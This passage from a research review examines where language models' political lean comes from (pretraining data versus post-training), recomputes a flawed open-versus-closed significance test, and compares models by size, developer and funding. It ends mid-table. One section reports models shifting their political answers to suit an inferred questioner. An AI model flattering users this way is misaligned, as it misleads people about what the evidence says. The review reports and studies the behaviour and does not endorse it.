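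The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the stages of OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which could be due to chance, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. Both the data and the models generally favoured welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Most of the datasets and models had weak positions on law and order.

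These correlations are less informative than they look, because each rests on only eight policies and the four pretraining datasets closely resemble one another. The average correlation between the datasets' positions is 0.96, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon2's data almost as well as its own. The correlations therefore can't show that a model got its positions from its own dataset. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, they also can't show that changing the data would change the model's positions.

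Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the positions are. Suppose a dataset scores +0.2 on four policies and −0.2 on the other four, while the model trained on it scores +0.9 on the first four and −0.9 on the others. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's positions are far stronger than those in the data.

Ceron and colleagues could trace when the lean arises only in OLMo 3. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, but more weakly, and it had no clear position on two of the eight policies. The example answers in the SFT mix took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five policies, yet training on them raised the correlation between data and model only from 0.91 to 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model already exists after pretraining. This is convincing for the direction of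 the lean, but a correlation doesn't measure how much post-training strengthened it.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) examined an earlier OLMo model's positions on 32 US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation with the post-training data. This is weak evidence that post-training doesn't matter, because the two post-training datasets had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the cases.

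### Early experiments with partisan text

Showing that data cause a lean requires changing the data. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that were already old. They continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each of six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. All copies of a model started with the same weights, so only the new text could explain why they ended up different.

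Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's score on the 20-point social scale from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. News moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, and Reddit moved it by 1.60. Adding more partisan text, or repeating it more often, didn't drive the model to the extremes.

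The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political lean, but not that such text caused the lean in today's assistants. RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Concentrated partisan text at the end of training may also affect a model differently from a few percent of political documents scattered through terabytes of other material.

Feng and colleagues also noticed that older models such as BERT were more socially conservative than the GPT series. They suggest this is because the older models learned more from books, while the newer ones learned mostly from the web, where writing tends to be more liberal. Differences between languages fit this idea. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models were most libertarian-left in English, and more centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian.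 But models tend to be less capable in languages with less training text, and confused answers can pull a score toward the centre.

### What human feedback changed

The case for post-training began with Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They gave nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For each question, the similarity between a model and a group is

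1 − W ÷ (N − 1),

where N is the number of possible answers and W measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Suppose that everyone in a group picks the first of four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always picks the second option is one step away, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with a model that it had tuned using human feedback.

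| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates, and the tuned model's were closest to those of liberals. But the tuned model matched every group worse than the base model did, and it ended up closest to liberals because their score fell least. The match got worse partly because the tuned model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people in real groups disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any real group of Democrats would give him.

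OpenAI's tuned models also came closer to educated and high-income Americans. This roughly matches the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI research project, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues don't claim that such raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated the models it sold. AI21's tuned model remained closest to moderates, much like the base models, so tuning doesn't automatically make a model more liberal.

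### Why base models are hard to test

If post-training creates the lean, base models should be neutral. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave political questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. They scored close to the centre, but he called the result inconclusive because random guessing produced nearly the same scores, many replies were invalid, and the valid ones were hard to interpret. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for conversational models. Rozado and his automated grader agreed on only 56% of a sample of base-model answers, against 93% for the conversational models.

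Later tests had similar problems. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Mistral Nemo's base model chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", for every policy. Answering this way also produces a centrist score on a balanced questionnaire.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, excluded Mistral Nemo for this reason and compared three model families whose base versions answered more consistently. They used policy questions from large American election surveys and placed the models on the same scale as the respondents. On the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The tuned models were around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 7B 3.4 points to the left and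 Falcon 3 2.9 points. Llama 3.1 70B moved only 1.0 point, because its base version was already at −1.73. The 2024 survey gave similar results, and Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also reports that base models score around zero and that tuning moves them significantly left. But base models can lean left when they write freely. In a later report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado had them write policy recommendations, and most of these leaned left, though generally less than the assistants' recommendations. OLMo 3's base model also leaned left.

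These findings conflict less than they seem to. For example, a base model might continue a question about immigration with an argument in favour 60% of the time and an argument against 40% of the time. On a scale from −1 to +1, it would score +0.2, which looks nearly neutral. If post-training then taught it to answer more consistently, it might argue in favour 95% of the time and score +0.9. A researcher who compared the two scores would attribute most of the lean to post-training, although its direction came from pretraining.

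Some of the evidence fits this account. Aldahoul and colleagues found that their base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The near-certainty of OpenAI's tuned model on the Pew questions also fits. However, the base models' mixed answers could also come from a tendency to support whatever a question proposes. Post-training might also add new positions instead of sharpening old ones, since the example answers for OLMo 3 leaned left by more than six to one.

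Post-training can also make models less willing to take a side. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% for a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% for a Qwen model. Forced-choice surveys like the one Aldahoul's team used can't detect this.

### Changing one stage at a time

Controlled experiments can separate the two stages by starting from the same base model and varying only the post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They trained each on one of two popular sets of example answers, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each reply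 as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of examples made a large difference. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. Both results reflect the examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach political values.

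Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. They concluded that this stage changed the models' positions little with two standard datasets, because the answers in a pair usually differed in style rather than position. This understates some of their results. One training method, SimPO, raised support by 0.18 on immigration, more than Alpaca had, and by 0.27 on climate change. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions, the effect depended on the method. DPO strongly reinforced positions the model already tended to take, but moved it only partway toward the opposite ones. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, hardly moved it.

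This suggests that example answers contribute more to the lean than human ratings do. Santurkar's team couldn't separate the two effects because developers had tuned some of the team's "human feedback" models on examples. Training on example answers could also explain why unrelated companies' models resemble one another. Rozado suggested in 2024 that developers may have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and so copied its lean, though he doubted that this could explain every model in his study.

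Training a model on a small number of slanted answers about one subject can shift its politics on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced way. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on each set. The copy trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the copy trained on left-leaning answers moved left. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3.

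Simply showing GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its instructions shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. So the model already associated free-market economics with conservative views on crime before Graham and colleagues retrained it, and the retraining made the association count for more. This gives both stages a role. Pretraining teaches a model which opinions tend to go together, and post-training can then activate a whole bundle of them through examples on a single subject. A developer who collects polished answers about, say, workplace policy could tilt a model's views on policing without knowing it. (The same sensitivity makes it cheap for users to retune an open-weight model on purpose.)

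The effects of training are not always so predictable. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the researcher trained one copy of a Qwen model to support sports teams from coastal states and another to support teams from the American South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Their political answers changed, but there was no clear reason why they changed as they did. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training on ordinary tasks such as summarisation and classification also affects political scores. Some of the political difference between a base model and an assistant may therefore be a side effect of training that has no political content.

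### Answers that suit the questioner

Post-training often rewards answers that please people, which can make a model adapt its opinions to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) attributes part of the measured lean to this effect. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left when the prompt didn't describe the user. Their answers shifted right when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican, and such rightward shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones. The models that initially leaned furthest left also shifted the most. On this account, the models answer an anonymous political questionnaire as if it came from a left-leaning person, perhaps a researcher.

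A simpler possible explanation is that a model that already leans left has more room to move right than left, so its shift would be lopsided even if it inferred nothing about the user. Still, the finding shows that the lean can be partly adjusted within a conversation. In real use the adjustment may be small unless users state their politics, since the Princeton team found that ChatGPT's memory of its users barely affected its answers.

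### How much of the lean is accuracy?

A model can also score as left-leaning because it is right about the facts. If politicians on one side deny that human activity is warming the climate, a model that reports the science will agree more often with the other side. Training the model to remove that lean would make it less accurate. If the same thing happens in many disputes about science, it could account for some of the lean that questionnaires measure.

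In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truth alone produces a lean. They worked with reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. Starting from Pythia base models in three sizes, they trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements, covering common misconceptions, school science, everyday facts and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the few political examples they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

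Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Fulay and colleagues suspected that style might be responsible. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could mistake right-leaning statements for false ones. The researchers tested this with a simple program that tracks only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the dataset of everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but not on the other three datasets.

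The lean usually grew with the size of the reward model. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that larger assistants agreed more with left-wing parties on Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting quiz. The accuracy explanation predicts this, since larger models generally know more. But larger models may also pick up a subtle slant in their training text more easily. And *Only a Little to the Left* found that size made little difference among open assistants.

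The results by topic are harder to explain by accuracy. In the truth-trained reward models, left-leaning statements had an advantage of about 0.23 points on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where the scientific evidence is much more one-sided. Right-leaning statements had an advantage of about 0.15 points on the death penalty and a slight one on taxation. School science can't settle how much power unions should have or whether the state should execute murderers. The reward models may instead have learned to prefer the kind of writing found in textbooks and encyclopedias, which Pythia could already have associated with left-leaning views during pretraining. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so its lean may also have affected how convincing each side sounded.

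Accuracy also has little bearing on disputes about values, such as same-sex marriage or the death penalty, where people can accept the same facts and still disagree. Where research supports a position typical of the right, an accurate model should lean right. The accuracy objection is therefore a good reason to check the facts on each question before calling an answer biased, but it can't justify a lean across questions of value.

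*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims of alignment, such as making models honest and harmless, lead to a left-wing lean by themselves. But people on the left and right disagree about what counts as harm, for example over abortion, so "harmless" doesn't favour either side until somebody defines it. The claim also fits poorly with the variety among tuned models. AI21's tuned model is moderate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoids taking sides.

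## Do open-weight models answer differently from closed ones?

Publishing a model's weights does not change them. If OpenAI put GPT-5's parameters online tomorrow, a downloaded copy would answer as the original does, apart from the effects of system prompts and filters. Open-weight and closed models can still differ as groups because different companies make them, with different budgets and concerns. A developer that cannot recall a model after release might train it more cautiously, while a small developer might do less safety training because it has less money. A gap between the two groups could come from anything that tends to accompany openness, so it doesn't show that openness itself is the cause.

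### The largest reported gap

Sakhawat and colleagues made the most direct comparison, giving three political quizzes to 26 models. On the SapplyValues scale of cultural progressivism, which runs from −10 to +10, they report an average of 4.54 for closed models and 2.58 for open-weight ones. The t-statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance), is 12.49, ignoring its sign. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of model did not really differ, is below 10⁻²⁵. Taken at face value, a p-value that small would all but rule out chance as the explanation for the gap.

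But the calculation treats each attempt at the quiz as a separate case. Every model took the quiz ten times, and the paper lists 110 results on each side, which is 11 models × 10 attempts. Its reported standard deviations, 1.465 and 0.757, then give

t = (4.543 − 2.578) ÷ √(1.465² ÷ 110 + 0.757² ÷ 110) = 1.965 ÷ 0.157 ≈ 12.5.

Ten attempts by GPT-5 still count as one model. Similarly, if a researcher compared the heights of Swedes and Italians by measuring 11 people from each country ten times, the measurements would be very accurate, but the sample would still be 22 people, not 220. The problem is severe here because Sakhawat and colleagues attribute about 91% of the variation in cultural scores to which model was answering, so the repeats add almost nothing to the comparison between groups.

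The grouping also appears to contain mistakes. The paper lists 13 closed and 13 open models, not 11 of each. The published averages exactly match those calculated from individual models' scores if gpt-oss-120b is counted as closed, Mistral Medium 3 is counted as open, and Grok 4, MiniMax-01, Kimi K2 and LongCat Flash are left out. The paper's list labels gpt-oss-120b as open and Mistral Medium 3 as closed. Kimi K2 was the most culturally progressive open model, so leaving it out would make the open group's average less culturally progressive.

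With all 26 models, the paper's own labels and one average score per model, the calculation becomes

t = (4.368 − 2.944) ÷ √(1.557² ÷ 13 + 1.042² ÷ 13) = 1.424 ÷ 0.520 ≈ 2.7.

The paper also wrongly lists MiniMax-01 as closed. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company that built it, released the weights when it announced the model. Moving MiniMax-01 to the open group widens the gap a little.

| Calculation | Closed average | Open average | t | p, roughly |
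|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, 110 attempts a side | 4.54 | 2.58 | 12.5 | below 10⁻²⁵ |
| The same 22 models, each counted once | 4.54 | 2.58 | 4.1 | 0.001 |
| All 26 models, with the paper's labels | 4.37 | 2.94 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| All 26 models, with MiniMax-01 as open | 4.52 | 2.91 | 3.1 | 0.005 |

The gap remains, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the published figure suggests. A p-value of 0.005 is reasonably strong evidence when it comes from one planned comparison of independent cases, but these cases aren't fully independent because several models share a developer.

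### A gap on culture, but not clearly on economics

Individual models' scores also allow the same comparison on the other quizzes, including 8 Values, which measures several political dimensions on a scale from 0 to 100. The table counts each model once and treats MiniMax-01 as open, giving 12 closed models and 14 open ones. With groups of this size, a difference with a t-statistic below about 2.1 could easily be due to chance.

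| Scale | Closed | Open | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural, SapplyValues (higher is more progressive) | 4.52 | 2.91 | 3.1 |
| Social, Political Compass (lower is more libertarian) | −5.45 | −3.36 | 4.3 |
| Societal, 8 Values (higher is more progressive) | 69.6 | 61.3 | 4.0 |
| Economic, SapplyValues (lower is further left) | −2.45 | −2.01 | 0.8 |
| Economic, Political Compass (lower is further left) | −4.26 | −3.21 | 1.9 |
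| Economic equality, 8 Values (higher is further left) | 68.6 | 67.0 | 0.6 |

The first three scales, including the Compass's social axis, all measure something close to cultural progressivism. The closed models score higher on culture in every quiz, so the gap is unlikely to come from one quiz's odd questions. However, the three results are not independent, because the same 26 models took all three quizzes. On economics, the closed models were slightly further left each time, but never by enough to rule out chance.

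Both groups are on the progressive side of every cultural scale. Even if the gap is real, switching from a typical closed model to a typical open one replaces a clear progressive lean on cultural issues with a milder one.

Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that closed models are more progressive because their developers do more safety training, but concede that they cannot establish this without the companies' training data or reward models. They also used closed access as a stand-in for the amount of safety training, which they didn't measure. This stand-in is rough because the makers of large open-weight models such as Llama and gpt-oss do safety training too.

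OpenAI's models don't explain the gap between closed and open models, even though they make up seven of the 13 that the paper labels closed. Those seven average 4.42 on the SapplyValues cultural scale, and the other six average 4.30. The scores of open and closed models also overlap a good deal. GPT-4.1 nano, a closed model, scores 1.72, lower than every open model except IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. The open-weight Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 5.13, above the closed average.

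### Open and closed models from the same developer

Comparing open-weight and closed models from one company, such as OpenAI or Google, removes some of these differences. The models have the same owner and legal setting, and probably share some staff, training data and rules about political answers. If openness mattered a great deal, the company's open and closed models should still differ consistently.

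| Model | Weights | Cultural, SapplyValues | Social, Compass | Economic, SapplyValues | Economic, Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 4.4 | −3.5 | −4.4 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | Closed | 3.7 | −5.5 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | Closed | 5.3 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 5.2 | −6.1 | −2.0 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Open | 2.1 | −3.5 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
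| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Closed | 3.4 | −5.6 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 7.4 | −7.8 | −3.7 | −6.5 |

At both companies, the open model is mostly less progressive on culture than the closed ones. The exception is GPT-5 nano, which scores as less progressive than gpt-oss on SapplyValues but looks more progressive on the Compass. This pattern within each company is the paper's best evidence that the cultural gap isn't just due to which companies publish their weights.

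The gap between open and closed models varies too much for openness to explain all of it. On the SapplyValues cultural scale, Gemma 3 scores 1.3 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash and Pro are both closed, yet they differ by 4.0 points, two and a half times the average open-closed gap. The two open models differ by 2.2 points, which is also more than that average.

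On economics, even the direction of the difference between gpt-oss and GPT-5 depends on the quiz. SapplyValues places gpt-oss well to the left of GPT-5, while the Political Compass places it to the right.

Open and closed models from the same developer still differ in ways that could affect their answers. Google and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of Gemini and GPT-5, but the closed model is probably larger and more expensive to train, because a company has little reason to give away its strongest model. The company may also have chosen different examples for each model's post-training. None of these studies ran either of two cleaner tests. One would compare the downloaded version of a finished model with a hosted product that uses the same weights, though this would test the system prompt and filters, not the training. In the other, a developer would train two models identically except for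 the precautions it adds before publishing one of them.

### Could model size explain the gap?

Comparisons of open and closed models often use small open models, because researchers can run them on their own computers. If larger models lean further left, large closed models will lean further left than small open ones even if openness has no effect.

The German voting-quiz study by Exler and colleagues gives this explanation some support. For each model, they divided the seats of an imaginary parliament among five parties, giving more seats to the parties the model agreed with more. They then averaged the seats' positions on a scale from −100% (only the left-wing Die Linke) to +100% (only the far-right AfD). Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left of centre, models with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones 22%. All of them had open weights, so closed weights can't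 explain the trend. But the study tested only a handful of models, and newer Llama models also leaned about 3 points further left than older ones of similar size.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* compares models of different sizes within three open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Cohere's Aya Expanse. This is a better design, since models in a family share a developer and much of their training. The larger models generally gave more libertarian-left answers on the Political Compass. Across 14 languages, Aya Expanse 8B's results fell in several quadrants, while nearly all of the 32B version's results fell in the libertarian-left one. The pattern was less clear in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian.

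Part of this trend could reflect competence, since weak models partly guess their answers, which pulls their scores toward the centre. Bigger models' lean would then be easier to measure, but not necessarily stronger. However, *Whose Side Are You On?* tested whether models kept the same stance across five ways of asking and found no steady link between size and consistency. Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version kept the same stance on 64.2% of politicians' posts, but the 12-billion version did so on only 49.9%.

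Size explains some of the gap in the 26-model comparison, but probably not all of it. Eight of the 14 open models have more than 100 billion parameters. They average 3.28 on the SapplyValues cultural scale, compared with 2.43 for the six smaller ones and 4.52 for the closed models. So the large open models are closer to the closed ones, but most of the distance remains. (The count of parameters is itself a crude yardstick. All eight large models use only part of their network at a time. MiniMax-01, for instance, uses 45.9 billion of its 456 billion parameters for each fragment of text.)

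Size doesn't consistently predict how the closed models score either. OpenAI's two nano models, the smallest in their series, average 2.70, below the average open model. But GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini each score 5.31, higher than the full-size versions. *Only a Little to the Left* compared open assistants and found little effect of size, which is another reason to doubt that bigger models always lean further left.

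In *How Far Will They Go?*, Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 open models from ten families and five countries to find out which ones a propagandist could use to run fake social media accounts. They measured each model's "Overton window", the range of political opinions it could reliably express on controversial topics. The open models were typically more willing to write left-leaning posts than right-leaning ones, and larger models tended to express a narrower range of opinions. Results also differed substantially between regions.

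Ruiz and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results can't show whether closed ones would be more restrictive. The results do show that publishing the weights doesn't remove the asymmetry between left and right. They also show why comparisons of open and closed models need to control for size. If a large closed model refuses to write opinions that a small open one will write, the reason may be its size rather than its closed weights.

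### Larger and newer comparisons find little difference

Barmettler tested 40 closed and 26 open models on the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire, more than anyone else discussed here, and treated each model as a single case. Neither openness (p = 0.870) nor country of origin (p = 0.872) predicted a model's political position. These high p-values don't prove that the groups are the same, but with 66 models, the test would very probably have detected a gap as large, relative to the models' spread, as the cultural gap on SapplyValues.

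The two results can both be right. Smartvote covers welfare, taxes, migration and much else, and Barmettler combined the answers into an overall position on a map of the Swiss parliament. Combining them would dilute a gap confined to cultural questions. Closed models may therefore be more progressive on gender or religion without being noticeably further left overall.

Peng, Yang and Lee (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, using questions on polarised subjects such as abortion and less polarised ones such as foreign policy. They found that neither size nor openness strongly predicted how models behaved. They suggest that a developer's approach to alignment and its institutional setting matter more, but they inferred this from what failed to explain the results and did not test it by changing a model's training.

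A questionnaire might miss differences that appear in ordinary writing. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, looked for these by asking four closed and four open models 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They asked for answers of several lengths and checked each answer against a professional debater's lists of the main arguments on both sides. Arguments that a model still made in a 50-word answer counted as higher priorities than those that appeared only in longer answers.

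All eight models prioritized libertarian and left-wing arguments, and the open models did so about as strongly as the closed ones. On the social scale, the average tilt was 0.27 for closed models and 0.26 for open ones, after subtracting the small tilt in the list of arguments itself. On the economic scale, the averages were 0.09 and 0.14, so the open models leaned slightly further left. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured how much space the models gave each side's arguments, the two groups were again almost equal.

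The open models in this test included large, recent ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, while the closed ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were mostly older. That may be why the cultural gap did not reappear. With only four models on each side, though, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The test also included another Google pair, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma had a weaker social tilt than Gemini (0.23 against 0.32) but a stronger economic one (0.16 against 0.12), so again neither model was consistently further left.

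The open models did take sides more readily than the closed ones. The four open models spent 15% to 23% of their words on their own judgments and recommendations, compared with 10% to 14% for the four closed ones. The open models also more often raised an authoritarian argument only to dismiss it. This may be because companies train their closed products to sound more neutral. But three of the four open models are Chinese, so nationality could explain the difference equally well. One of those three, Qwen3.7-Plus, may not be open. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan count it as open, but Barmettler classed its predecessor, Qwen 3.5 Plus, as closed. If Qwen3.7-Plus is counted as closed, the two groups overlap.

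Open-weight and closed models also differ in how often they refuse. *Framing the Narrative (2026)* tested how models' political answers change when the prompt describes the user. All three closed models refused more than 1% of these requests at the first attempt, while every open-weight model except two generations of Llama refused less than 1%. Openness made less difference to the answers themselves. The user's stated ideology shifted the answers of closed models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna in the same way as those of the open ones, and it had a larger effect on every model than any other detail about the user.

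### Developers differ more than the two groups do

Open-weight models are too varied to have a single political character. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) showed this by testing seven of them for unequal treatment of countries, which is separate from left-right bias. The study described invented war crimes and other violations of international law to each model, then swapped the names of the attacking and attacked countries. An even-handed model should give the same legal analysis both times. A model grader scored the differences from 0 to 15.

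Neither openness nor size predicts well how inconsistently a model answers about pairs of countries in conflict or political tension. On these pairs, gpt-oss-120b had an average inconsistency score of 2.87 and Qwen3.5-122B had 4.96. Some inconsistency is normal in long answers, so Abboud and colleagues subtracted each model's score on fictional countries and on real ones without a recent conflict. The remaining difference ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, even though all the models have public weights. Before the subtraction, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 4.53, much worse than gpt-oss-120b but better than the Qwen model, which is six times its size.

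When one model differs from the others, its developer is usually a more natural explanation than whether its weights are open. *PoliticsBench (2026)* tested eight models in role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, though its answers varied so much that this could be chance. In the Swedish writing tests, the open-weight DeepSeek resembled Claude and Gemini, while the closed GPT and Grok differed from them. American readers saw little slant in Google's or DeepSeek's answers.

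The table groups the main comparisons by what separates their results. "Developer" here covers every choice a company makes, from the training data to the tone of the answers, so a difference between developers doesn't show which choice caused it.

| Study | Do results divide by openness? | Do results divide by developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues, quizzes | Yes on culture, not clearly on economics | Yes, with large gaps inside both groups |
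| Barmettler, Swiss questionnaire | No | Little, since the models cluster tightly |
| Peng and colleagues, partisan questions | Not strongly | Suggested, but not tested directly |
| Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, choice of arguments | No, though open models may give more verdicts | Somewhat |
| *Framing the Narrative*, answers to described users | Mostly yes for refusals, no for shifts in position | Llama is the exception on refusals |
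| Röttger and colleagues, writing requests | No | Mainly on Chinese politics |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, Swedish writing requests | No | Yes, GPT and Grok stand apart |
| *PoliticsBench*, role-play | Not compared | Yes, Grok stands apart |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers' ratings | No | Yes |
| Phan and colleagues, paired prompts | No | Yes, and by version |

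## Does the profit motive, or its absence, change the answers?

Developers differ from one another more than open and closed models do as groups, and one difference is how they fund their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need customers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that makes OLMo, and the Swiss public institutions that make Apertus do not depend on sales in the same way. No study found so far isolates the effect of funding on political answers. Doing so would require comparing two models with the same training text, size and post-training budget, one built to earn money and one not. The available evidence is indirect and comes from differences among companies, a few tests of non-commercial models, and companies' behaviour after the US government, a very large customer, asked for "unbiased" AI.

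### Why profit might matter, and why it might not

A company that wants to sell to everyone has a reason not to annoy either side. In the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers of every party rated answers without a slant highest for quality. But Brookings notes that users also tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, so a company might earn more by pleasing its most valuable customers.

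Whether profit rewards political neutrality depends on how much subscribers on each side pay and how strongly they react to a slant. Suppose a company's subscribers each pay $20 a month, and making its model lean left would gain three subscribers on the left and lose four on the right. The company would lose $20 a month, so neutrality would be more profitable. If left-leaning subscribers instead paid an average of $40 because more of them bought the premium plan, the same slant would bring in $120 and lose $80, for a net gain of $40 a month.

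Government purchasing rules matter because a large enough buyer could outweigh both groups. The commercial pressure could also be close to zero. OpenAI reports that users rarely ask politically slanted questions, and someone who pays for coding help may not care how the model answers questions about rent control. In that case, a company loses little by leaving in place whatever lean its training produced.

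Nonprofits don't need to please customers, but they still have staff who choose the training examples and funders who can withdraw support. According to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Ai2 relies on Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA for computing power and, unlike the Swiss and Spanish public AI projects, is not under public control. This dependence gives the two companies leverage, but it isn't evidence that either has influenced OLMo's politics. A nonprofit's model could also lean left because it trains on much the same web text as everyone else's.

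### Companies with the same motive get different results

Commercial models differ more than they should if the need for profit produced one particular lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoids taking sides, GPT-5.5 often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test, and Grok 4.7 mostly named Republicans when Convovo demanded that it pick a candidate. Corporate form doesn't explain the differences either. In Anthropic's test of paired prompts, the models from Google and Meta, the two conventional listed corporations, came first and last.

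Gab, the right-wing platform behind the chatbot Arya, is the clearest case of a company serving a political niche. Brookings gave Arya the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both axes of the Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined. But Arya's answers varied across three attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

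The profit motive could explain both Arya, which suits Gab's audience, and a more cautious model, which suits a company that sells to schools and banks. But it is a weak explanation because it fits almost any result once the result is known. A proper test would have to predict a model's lean from the developer's customers before anyone measured the lean.

### Non-commercial models of similar size

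Size can affect a model's measured lean, so it is fairest to compare nonprofit and public models with commercial models of similar size. The table gives the evidence for the three best-known non-commercial model families.

| Model | Parameters | Political test | Comparison with commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 13 billion | IssueBench writing requests | Almost the same stances as Llama and Qwen models of similar size |
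| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | Statements from European voting quizzes | Leaned left on most policies, but the test included no Llama, Qwen or Gemma model |
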